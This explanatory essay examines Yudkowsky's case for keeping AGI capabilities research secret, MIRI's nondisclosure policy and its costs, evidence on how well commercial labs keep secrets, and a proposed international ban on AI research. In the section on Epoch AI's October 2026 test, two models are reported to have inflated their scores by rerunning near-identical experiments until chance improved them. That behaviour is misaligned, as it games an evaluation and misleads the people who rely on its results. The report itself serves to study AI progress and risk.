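# Yudkowsky's case against AGI labs publishing capabilities research, and the objections to it

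## What did Yudkowsky ask of AI labs, and why?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. For about two decades he has warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as able as people across nearly all mental tasks, could kill everyone unless its builders first work out alignment, or how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People in the field distinguish alignment work from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Yudkowsky thinks far more capabilities research should be closed research, meaning that an organisation deliberately keeps the results to itself or to a small group within it.

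Yudkowsky explained his reasons in a text chat in early September 2021, answering questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous even to him. MIRI published a lightly edited and partly redacted transcript on 11 November 2021. By then MIRI had kept most of its own work "nondisclosed by default" for three years: results stayed internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The chat covers much more than the publication of research. Yudkowsky gave his figures in passing without deriving them, so they are better read as illustrations of his argument than as forecasts.

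### Burning the time that remains

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the time left until somebody builds AGI, which he described in the MIRI transcript as a commons that AI researchers have an incentive to burn. A researcher who publishes a striking result gets status and a higher salary, while everyone bears the harm of a slightly earlier AGI. Overfishing works the same way, since no single boat empties the sea and a captain who stays in port only loses the catch.

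Yudkowsky argued that how much time a result burns depends on how much of it gets out. He listed five steps: a quiet internal result, a result that the lab announces and demonstrates, a paper on the method, the code, and the model itself. He did not explain why each step burns more time than the last, but the reasons are easy to infer. A result kept inside the lab gives rivals nothing unless it leaks. A public demonstration doesn't reveal the method, but it shows every other lab that the goal is reachable. (A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can and cannot do, is similar because it need not reveal how anyone built the system.) A paper supplies the method, and code saves rivals the work of implementing it. Releasing the model gives them the finished system; if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, it is an open-weight model. Each step also brings the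 researchers more prestige inside and outside the lab, which rewards them for burning more time.

Yudkowsky's account does not measure how much a publication shortens the time left before AGI. A paper that beats a rival's by two weeks shortens that time by two weeks at most, but an idea that nobody else would have had for five years might shorten it by a good part of five years. He did not separate these cases, and the strength of his complaint depends heavily on which is typical.

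### Three months or two years

Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be a system that its owners could strengthen by adding computing power. He also expected an extended period in which adding too much would kill everyone, because nobody would yet have aligned the system well enough. A careful lab would have to limit the system's computing power during that period while it worked on alignment. To do this, it would need lead time, which is the time the leading developer has before a rival can build an equally powerful system.

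In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky argued that if a lab publishes as usual until it is obvious that its system will scale to AGI, and only then stops, almost all the prerequisites will already be public. Somebody else would then need only about three more months of work, and more groups would follow. He contrasted this with a builder that prevents the technology from spreading and has two years to work. Both figures refer to the time available to the careful lab, not the time it needs.

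In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project writes extra code, runs extra tests and cannot always do things the fastest way. He proposed that it would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that has the same ideas and similar computers but cuts every corner. He supported this mostly by analogy to rockets, hospital equipment and space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

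He thought a late closure useless because a short lead would not cover the extra time the careful route takes. If the reckless route to AGI takes one year from a given stock of ideas, the careful route takes at least eighteen months. A lab with a three-month lead loses by at least three months, while a lab with a two-year lead has up to eighteen months to spare. If the reckless route takes four years, the careful one takes at least six, and even a two-year lead leaves no margin. A three-month lead is enough only if the reckless route would take less than six months, and perhaps not even then, since the 50% is a minimum.

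Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had tried in July 2017 to list what the extra time would be used for. In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, he imagined a company that could, if it were reckless, have its system improving itself within a year. In one scenario, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks along forbidden lines, but the system's internal workings are too opaque for anyone to classify its thoughts. In another, the team finds that the system's goals do not match theirs and that they cannot change those goals without rebuilding large parts of the system. Soares warned that the list was narrow and that he expected the real trouble to come earlier and be worse. Still, the list helps explain the two-year figure, because the delay consists of redesign and retraining after a problem is discovered. The introduction to the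 list also counts a lab's unpublished "accumulated capabilities ideas" as part of its lead, so a lab that publishes them gives up time it will later want.

In Yudkowsky's argument, the danger comes from the first developer willing to increase its AGI's capabilities to a dangerous level, which may not be the second to build AGI. In one of his scenarios, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reaches AGI first and holds back. Somebody else follows within a year, and if that is Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, it may hold back as well. Within two years the technology begins to reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists and intelligence agencies, and he could not see how the world would survive that. In another version, three groups show restraint and the fourth does not. Restraint by the leading labs therefore delays the danger only for as long as the technology takes to spread.

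### Secrets inside the lab

Yudkowsky thought that not publishing would be too little if everyone on the staff still knew everything. In the MIRI transcript, he gave the example of a company where 150 people all know the key ideas and every system administrator can access the code and the models. He expected some of the 150 to talk about the work over a beer with outsiders present. He also expected people of doubtful loyalty to copy the files once it became clear that something momentous was under way. He therefore wanted organisations to silo information so that staff learn only the secrets they need for their work, as places that handle very sensitive data already do.

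Yudkowsky worried about theft at least as much as disclosure. He said that if the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stole the code, it would not be enough for China and Russia to sensibly decide against running it if France gave its copy to three French companies. Fear of theft is dangerous too, since builders who expect an arms race may push their own system too far too early. A stolen copy of the code also eliminates a lab's lead immediately, however few papers the lab has published. The whole scheme therefore requires security, because a lab that stopped publishing but didn't secure its servers would have the drawbacks of secrecy without the benefit.

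*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) includes "research closure", which means keeping a project's results from leaving it, as one item among several. Yudkowsky drafted the document in 2017, and MIRI released it almost unedited on 30 May 2022. In the discussion below it, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, quoted the institute's 2017 description of an "operationally adequate" project, which listed research closure alongside strong operational security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy priority on alignment. MIRI believed in 2017 that no existing project met all of these conditions. The other conditions matter because secrecy at a badly led lab protects that lab's lead.

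### The request itself

In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky asked AI research groups in general, and DeepMind above all, to let researchers leave their discoveries unpublished and still earn internal credit, high salaries and promotion. He also wanted researchers to be able to work in partitions that did not share ideas with the rest of the company. "I wish people were allowed to not destroy the world," he wrote. He stressed that the social and corporate support had to be real, since an option on paper that ruined the careers of those who took it would change nothing. The request was modest given how bleak his argument was. He did not demand in the chat that all labs stop publishing, and he thought it futile to wish that everyone would act against their own incentives.

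A lab could grant all of this while most of its staff went on publishing. Yudkowsky hoped that some unusually intelligent researchers would choose not to publish once they lost nothing by it. That would be a real change, but a much smaller one than his premises seem to call for. If one published breakthrough can erase the leading lab's lead, a voluntary scheme still leaves that lead exposed to breakthroughs by researchers who keep publishing. The scheme also leaves the choice to individual researchers, but executives often decide whether to demonstrate or release a product, and the scheme does not change their incentives.

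Yudkowsky also had a few machine learning ideas of his own to try, which he said would take sizeable closed projects full of trustworthy people. As far as he knew, no such projects existed. He suggested working with five particular people at Anthropic, walled off from the rest of the company, or with a partition at DeepMind that reported perhaps only to its head, Demis Hassabis. One anonymous guest thought this quite feasible. The guest said DeepMind and OpenAI already held some work back, so only trustworthy specialists and computing power were scarce. But Yudkowsky said explicitly that he wanted more closed and siloed research at DeepMind whether or not he ever worked on it.

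### OpenAI's founding idea

Yudkowsky's harshest words were for OpenAI's founding idea of openness. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit, the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. Fortune (2015) reported the same day that they seemed to be reacting against AI research that companies often published but that commercial interests ultimately guided. Yudkowsky said that "open AI" sounded to him like "the worst possible strategy for making the game board as unplayable as possible". He added that he would think again if the organisation changed its name to "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in the original mission.

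Some of this was unfair to OpenAI as it stood in 2021. In a mission statement written when it had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, OpenAI had already qualified the promise. It said it would not keep information private for private benefit, but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping some things private. Yudkowsky's real target was the founding idea, and there the two sides disagree about what the main risk is. If it is that a few owners of AGI will use it for themselves, wide distribution is a protection. Yudkowsky thinks the main risk is a system that nobody can control, whoever owns it, so every additional owner is one more person who might turn the dial up.

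### His own doubts, and what the argument needs

Yudkowsky did not expect his proposals to achieve much. Beyond his request to DeepMind, he mentioned in the MIRI transcript that someone might persuade more AGI groups to go closed, or to coordinate to avoid an arms race if several of them reached AGI, but he was not sure that either could be done. Even in plausible best cases, he knew of no way to delay the next competitor by more than a couple of years. He thought none of this would save anyone without technical progress on alignment, for which the world was waiting on a "miracle". He wanted closure because such a miracle would still take time to put to use. He was also wary of stirring up public fear of AI, which he thought governments would treat as a reason to build AGI first. His call for a legal ban came later.

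The case for closed research therefore rests on a chain of premises, and several of them are open to challenge:

- Publication speeds rivals up by a meaningful amount. If competent groups would soon find the same things for themselves, there is little time to save. Yudkowsky's three months is an assertion, and he offered no comparison of labs that published with labs that did not.
- A lab can keep its secrets for years, against gossip, departing staff and foreign intelligence services. He doubted this himself, at least for labs as they then were.
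- Alignment takes substantial extra time, more than a late-closing lab would have and less than an early-closing one might. This was in dispute from the start. Among the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the forum version of the transcript, a researcher posting as adamShimi objected that nearly everyone else in the field thought it possible to align systems built with current methods, if perhaps very hard. Others replied that "very hard" was all Yudkowsky needed. They have a point, since his argument turns on delay, but an alignment method that was quick to apply would undo most of it.
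- The lab in front will spend its lead on safety. Nothing about secrecy guarantees this, and a lab could as easily use the time to build something stronger.
- More owners mean more danger. This fails if wide access does more to protect people from a reckless or tyrannical developer than it does to create new ones.
- Secrecy about capabilities does not hold up alignment research by more than the time it saves. Alignment researchers need systems to study and colleagues to correct them, and Yudkowsky himself thought the field was making far too little progress. He did not weigh this cost in the chat.

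## What happened when MIRI kept its own research private?

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the institute's nondisclosed-by-default policy in November 2018. He wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that when MIRI released a result, the reason would usually be that it expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018).

Yudkowsky argues that labs should withhold capabilities research because it does harm when it spreads. MIRI, however, was withholding alignment research that might also help capabilities. Soares accepted that these findings would be useless unless they eventually reached the people who build AI systems, so MIRI's secrecy could delay the research it wanted to spread.

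The policy mainly affected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train today's AI systems. They hoped to find a way to build capable systems that people could understand and direct from the start, and they tested their ideas by writing software.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

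Soares's first reason was that he thought people at MIRI would reach the critical insights sooner if they didn't stop to explain and defend each step. Speed mattered because many of them were alarmed by how quickly machine learning was advancing.

Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares added that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood the motives behind them, though that could also be a reason to explain those motives better.

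The third reason was that alignment research might spill over into capabilities, and Soares used two analogies to show why this was hard to predict. One was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. Given the bounds 4 and 9, for example, a square-root operation returns the bounds 2 and 3. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation runs no faster. If alignment research were like this, it would make AI more reliable without making it more powerful, and MIRI should share it as widely as possible.

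Soares's other analogy was probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though probability theory cannot pick out pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Similarly, an alignment theory of this kind might open new routes to capabilities five or ten years later. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

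The analogies show that spillover could happen, but not how likely it is. They also don't clearly show when a result becomes safe to release. Soares expected MIRI to get better at judging this. He conceded that waiting leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone else will duplicate the work.

MIRI's worry about its ideas spilling over into capabilities research is also in tension with its haste. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research. Haste matters most in that case. MIRI could reasonably hold both views because it was unsure how much time remained, but if the time was short, the main justification for keeping research private had to be that it made the research faster.

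Soares's fourth reason for keeping research private was that he thought it would help researchers think. He said that researchers, himself included, tended to flinch from ideas that might help capabilities before working out whether they really would. MIRI had tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, and people reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Under the policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before sharing it outside MIRI. Soares expected "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". His evidence was researchers' reports about their own thinking, and he offered no comparison of what they produced in closed rooms with what they produced elsewhere.

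### The price MIRI expected to pay

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to discover which of them it worked well with. It planned to offset some of this.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights. Soares was not very worried, because he thought few of them were getting much from its work anyway.
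- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and carry social costs.

He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the lost feedback, the lost funding and the overhead. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it no longer saw outreach as its particular strength.

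Outsiders discussed the policy in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to the announcement. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for research, because isolation helps people focus, but very bad for building the field of alignment. Donald Hobson worried that people who were not researchers yet, but might join MIRI in five years, could not prepare by reading the work it withheld. TurnTrout, a commenter who was planning a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated if it duplicated MIRI's unpublished insights. Soares had invited researchers in that position to get in touch or consider joining, but this helps only those MIRI is willing to let in.

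MIRI kept publishing some of its theoretical work, and Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and the institute had agreed to make an exception for his research agenda. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older theoretical programme, predicted how much progress its public results would show in each of five areas. In MIRI's review of 2018, he scored three areas below his prediction and two equal to it. MIRI explained that the scores were a poor guide to overall progress because more of its research had stayed private than he had expected. It made no such predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

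### Judging work that outsiders cannot see

Before Soares's 2018 policy, a funder could send MIRI's papers to experts for review. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, did this in 2016 with four of its own technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, all anonymous. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) called the result a very valuable record of how experts responded to MIRI's papers. Nobody could have the private research reviewed this way without MIRI's cooperation. The policy allowed MIRI to show findings to selected groups, so a large funder might have negotiated a confidential review, but a small donor probably could not have.

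MIRI's accounts show that it raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, and that the number of new donors fell by 27%. These declines don't show that keeping research private drove donors away, because MIRI announced the policy only in November 2018, and the 2017 total included many gifts from people who had made money on cryptocurrency.

By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million for the year, according to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Open Philanthropy supplied roughly two thirds of that, compared with just over a quarter in 2018, so MIRI had come to depend much more on one funder. Everyone else gave about $2 million, down from about $3.7 million in 2018. A single cryptocurrency investor gave $1.02 million in 2018, and that year's fundraiser brought in $951,000, while MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020. Those two items are enough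 to explain the drop, so it does not show that ordinary donors stopped giving because they could not assess MIRI's private research.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, made a more basic objection in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She argued that MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors based on extraordinary claims about its importance, then withheld the information they needed to check those claims and to judge whether the secrecy was justified. This is a problem even if MIRI was honest, because outsiders may be unable to tell an institute guarding a dangerous discovery from one with nothing to guard.

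### Secrets between colleagues

Taylor left before Soares announced the policy, but by her account MIRI was already secretive in 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) wrote that many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) She said MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project might have to admit it. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would connect people doing similar work.

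Taylor also said that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would bring it sooner. This goes well beyond Yudkowsky's argument for secrecy about capabilities research, since a forecast neither demonstrates a new capability nor explains how to build one. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she added that MIRI seemed to put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, and that being denied information made researchers suspicious of their own and each other's motives.

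Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in places and that the two had often miscommunicated. In his later account of the rule, he said that various researchers had wanted closed projects and had debated at length whether to keep the results, the research directions and even the participants' names private. He said he had told them to come to him with any trouble so that they could get back to work. Taylor maintained that she had heard the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above, and had objected to it. She acknowledged that MIRI might have changed it afterwards and that not everyone remembered it. Both accounts could be roughly right if the researchers asked for privacy and the management turned their request into a general rule.

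Other readers, some of whom had first-hand experience of classified work, thought such rules were normal, for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky gave for siloing. Taylor answered that this rule hid only who had a secret project. MIRI could have let people say they had one without saying what it was, and the research would have stayed just as secret. This seems right, at least for such a small staff. A rule against asking would also have undermined the benefit that Soares later claimed for the policy, since researchers can't easily try out risky ideas on colleagues who aren't allowed to ask about their work.

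Thomas Kwa, who also described his time doing research at MIRI, shared Taylor's complaint about pace. He wanted readers to discuss how policies on hazardous information slow research down, according to *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*.

### The private programme fails

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved in MIRI's 2017 programme expected the research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI described its progress on the programme as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. One reason was that they were moving too slowly, given how hard they thought alignment was and how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others moved on to different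 experiments.

Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not mention secrecy, but it may have contributed, since an outside critic might have spotted a flaw in the theory two years sooner. MIRI might equally have spent those years writing explanations and failed anyway. It is hard to tell, because MIRI was one small institute attempting something very speculative, and nobody ran the same programme in the open. MIRI also announced the failure without a technical account of what it had tried, so other researchers could not diagnose it or learn which dead ends to avoid.

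Comparing the private programme with the theoretical research that MIRI published reveals little about the effects of secrecy. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, wrote that many of the theoretical team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He thought the big research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. (He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant somewhat later work.) But the two efforts tackled different problems by different methods, and MIRI kept most of its other research private too. Secret work also can't influence the rest of a field, because other researchers can't take up ideas that haven't been made public.

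During the pandemic in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. MIRI reported that research felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The largest change was the decision to move away from the 2017 programme. If close contact helped the researchers see that the programme was failing, that is weak evidence against keeping secrets between colleagues, but not against keeping them from the public.

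MIRI's experience is also a poor guide to what would happen if a lab kept its capabilities research private, as Yudkowsky wanted. A lab can test a new method by running it, without telling outsiders. Soares admitted in 2018 that MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Outside criticism matters far more when progress is judged that way, so MIRI probably had more to lose from secrecy than a capabilities team would.

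MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it explained the change at the start of 2024. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it later drafted one. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than it expected. In 2018 Soares had justified keeping research private partly by saying that MIRI should leave outreach to others and get on with research, but that reason no longer applied once MIRI's main work was persuading governments.

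## Can secrecy slow the spread of AI capabilities?

The obvious practical objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that leading AI labs can't keep their capabilities secret for long enough to matter. Secrecy was easier for MIRI, which was small, had speculative ideas, and had no competitor trying to build the same thing. DeepMind has many more staff, rivals who want what it knows, and products that show the public what it has achieved.

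Yudkowsky thought a careful lab could use a lead of two years but not one of three months. Secrecy is therefore worth having if it adds many months to a lab's lead, even if every secret eventually gets out. Secrets can get out because researchers want credit, staff leave or talk, someone steals them, or rivals have the same idea or learn from a released product.

### What labs have stopped publishing

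Yudkowsky wanted labs to reward researchers who chose not to publish. DeepMind has since made publishing harder for all its researchers instead. The Financial Times reported the change in April 2025 after talking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that the lab now delayed certain papers by six months and required researchers to get several approvals. Researchers' desire for credit is therefore a weaker obstacle to secrecy than it looked in 2021, because an employer can overrule it. The restrictions may drive some staff away. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was struggling to keep top researchers, but it also described lost technical ground and a staff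 revolt over defence work, so the publication rules may have contributed little to the problem.

The scientists said DeepMind wanted to protect its competitive edge. They also said it had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of result gives a rival a new method, so withholding it does little to achieve Yudkowsky's goal of slowing the spread of capabilities.

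Anthropic has given a reason for secrecy closer to Yudkowsky's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It might have said this because it was worried about a dangerous race or because it wanted to protect its business.

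### Departing staff, theft and copying

DeepMind also tries to slow the spread of knowledge through departing staff. Former employees described agreements that barred them from working for a rival while DeepMind kept paying them, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. The bans commonly lasted six months, or a year for some senior researchers. That is a real delay in a fast-moving field, but it is well short of two years, and the agreements don't stop anyone from talking. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no agreements of this kind.

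There is much less public evidence about theft, partly because a lab may not notice it or may prefer not to admit it. One commenter on *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a forum post criticising a proposed ban on AI research, suggested that the Chinese lab DeepSeek might have stolen intellectual property and smuggled chips, but said they did not know what to believe about it. We can't infer how often theft happens from such an uncertain example.

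A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or seeing its code or parameters. It does this by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The developer can block suspicious accounts, but it can't easily tell every copier from a paying customer.

### Ideas that more than one person has

Secrecy gains little if competent rivals would soon have found the same thing anyway. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This often helps with problems that take several steps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and that people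 at OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. If so, keeping a paper about it secret would hardly have delayed its spread.

However, Christiano also thought the technique had failed to spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. So an idea can occur to several people long before the field adopts it, and a paper might still have led the field to adopt this one sooner. The outsiders also found the technique by experimenting with GPT-3, which they could not have done if OpenAI had kept the model to itself. The example is strong evidence against releasing a model and then trying to keep simple ways of using it secret, but much weaker evidence against withholding both.

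In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a different example, a single 2017 paper that they argue started the whole boom in language models. The paper, mostly by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, a design that made it practical to train useful AI systems on specialised commercial chips. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing that paper now.

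*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The paper equates this to around two years of ordinary progress. On that estimate, keeping the transformer secret would have set other labs back by about two years if nobody had reinvented it, and by less if somebody had. Reinvention seems likely, since other researchers had already published the attention mechanism at its core. But the estimate only counts saved computation, and the delay could have been longer if the transformer was also what persuaded companies to spend heavily on larger models.

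Yudkowsky wanted a two-year lead. But a two-year lead in 2017 would not have helped Google align an AGI that was still many years away, unless Google had kept making discoveries and kept those secret too. Publishing the transformer mattered a great deal, whereas publishing chain-of-thought prompting hardly mattered, perhaps because the prompting idea was easier to test. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try a new prompt in minutes, but testing a new model design requires training runs. Secrecy therefore probably protects the results of expensive experiments better than it protects ideas that people can test quickly.

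AI systems could shorten these delays if they learned to rediscover what a rival was withholding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026. The group gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignored how much its method slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical runs until they got a better result by chance.

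Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, did better but did not fully match it. They may have done better because they were better researchers, not because they knew the method. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and it still fell short of the paper's score. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having it. This partly supports Yudkowsky's case for secrecy, since withheld methods are harder for today's models to reinvent than one might fear. It also weakens his case against publishing, since a published method helps a rival less if the rival can't make it work. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

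### Rivals a few months behind

AI has progressed very quickly since labs became more secretive. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, the length roughly triples during a six-month embargo.

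This doesn't show that secrecy failed, because spending on computing rose enormously over the same period and progress might have been even faster if labs had published everything. The gap between the leaders and their followers is more informative, since secrecy should lengthen it.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to put the lag at about 4.4 months. The lag was somewhat longer in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch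 up in around six months.

All of these figures are much closer to Yudkowsky's three months than to his two years. They may understate the lead, because they compare released models and a lab can have a stronger one it hasn't released. They don't show how the followers caught up, whether by distillation, hiring, published research, theft or their own inventions. But they suggest that the current kind of secrecy doesn't give anyone a long lead.

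Current commercial secrecy, however, is a poor test of what Yudkowsky proposed. He ranked a public demonstration as more harmful than a quiet internal result, and commercial labs demonstrate their best work whenever they launch a product. Customers can then probe the product, and rivals can train on its answers. DeepMind's embargo ends after six months, whether or not the field is closer to solving alignment. Yudkowsky also wanted silos, strong security and a lab that would use its lead to work on safety. Commercial secrecy guarantees none of these, and a company that hides a method to sell a better product is still competing with other labs on capabilities.

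A fair test of secrecy would need a capable lab to keep its models, results and methods inside a small trusted group for years. That lab would give up most of its revenue and would probably struggle to pay for the computers it needed to stay ahead. This may be the most serious practical problem with voluntary closure, because the labs best able to keep a lead fund it by releasing products.

### Making publication illegal

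Yudkowsky and Soares now favor a legal ban over voluntary restraint. *Why a research ban?* argues for making it illegal to publish more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private, and that some might set up underground networks to share results. But they guess that a ban would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", leaving a small remainder for police and intelligence agencies to deal with. They give no evidence for that number. The reasoning is plausible even if the number is wrong, since an illegal project would have trouble getting the high salaries, open recruitment and enormous computers that leading AI research currently depends on. A ban would also bind the executives and uncooperative researchers whom Yudkowsky's 2021 request left free to carry on.

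Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The agreement would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models.

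The agreement also restricts research because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on training less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it.

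The hardware rules would weaken in the same way. Up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about a week to perform 10^22. A single discovery as large as the transformer would use up more than 40% of the four-year margin at once.

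The draft defines restricted research by its likely effects. The definition covers training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or greatly reduce the computation they need, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. An international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to prevent. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

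To verify compliance, Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted or closely related topics, and tracking where they are employed. The United States and China would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research. Each country would provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident.

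Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they think millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect intelligence agencies to notice any large secret project, but admit that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. This gap is serious because new approaches that need little computing power are one of their main reasons for restricting research.

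### Objections to a ban

Officials would first have to recognise the research they were supposed to stop. Nuclear secrets, such as a bomb design or a figure for critical mass, were relatively easy to identify, and anyone who learned one still needed uranium or plutonium. With AI, nobody may know whether a new training method significantly improves general capabilities until someone has tried it at scale. The draft agreement relies on controlling AI chips in the way that nuclear agreements control uranium. That works for large training runs, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a student may publish a paper.

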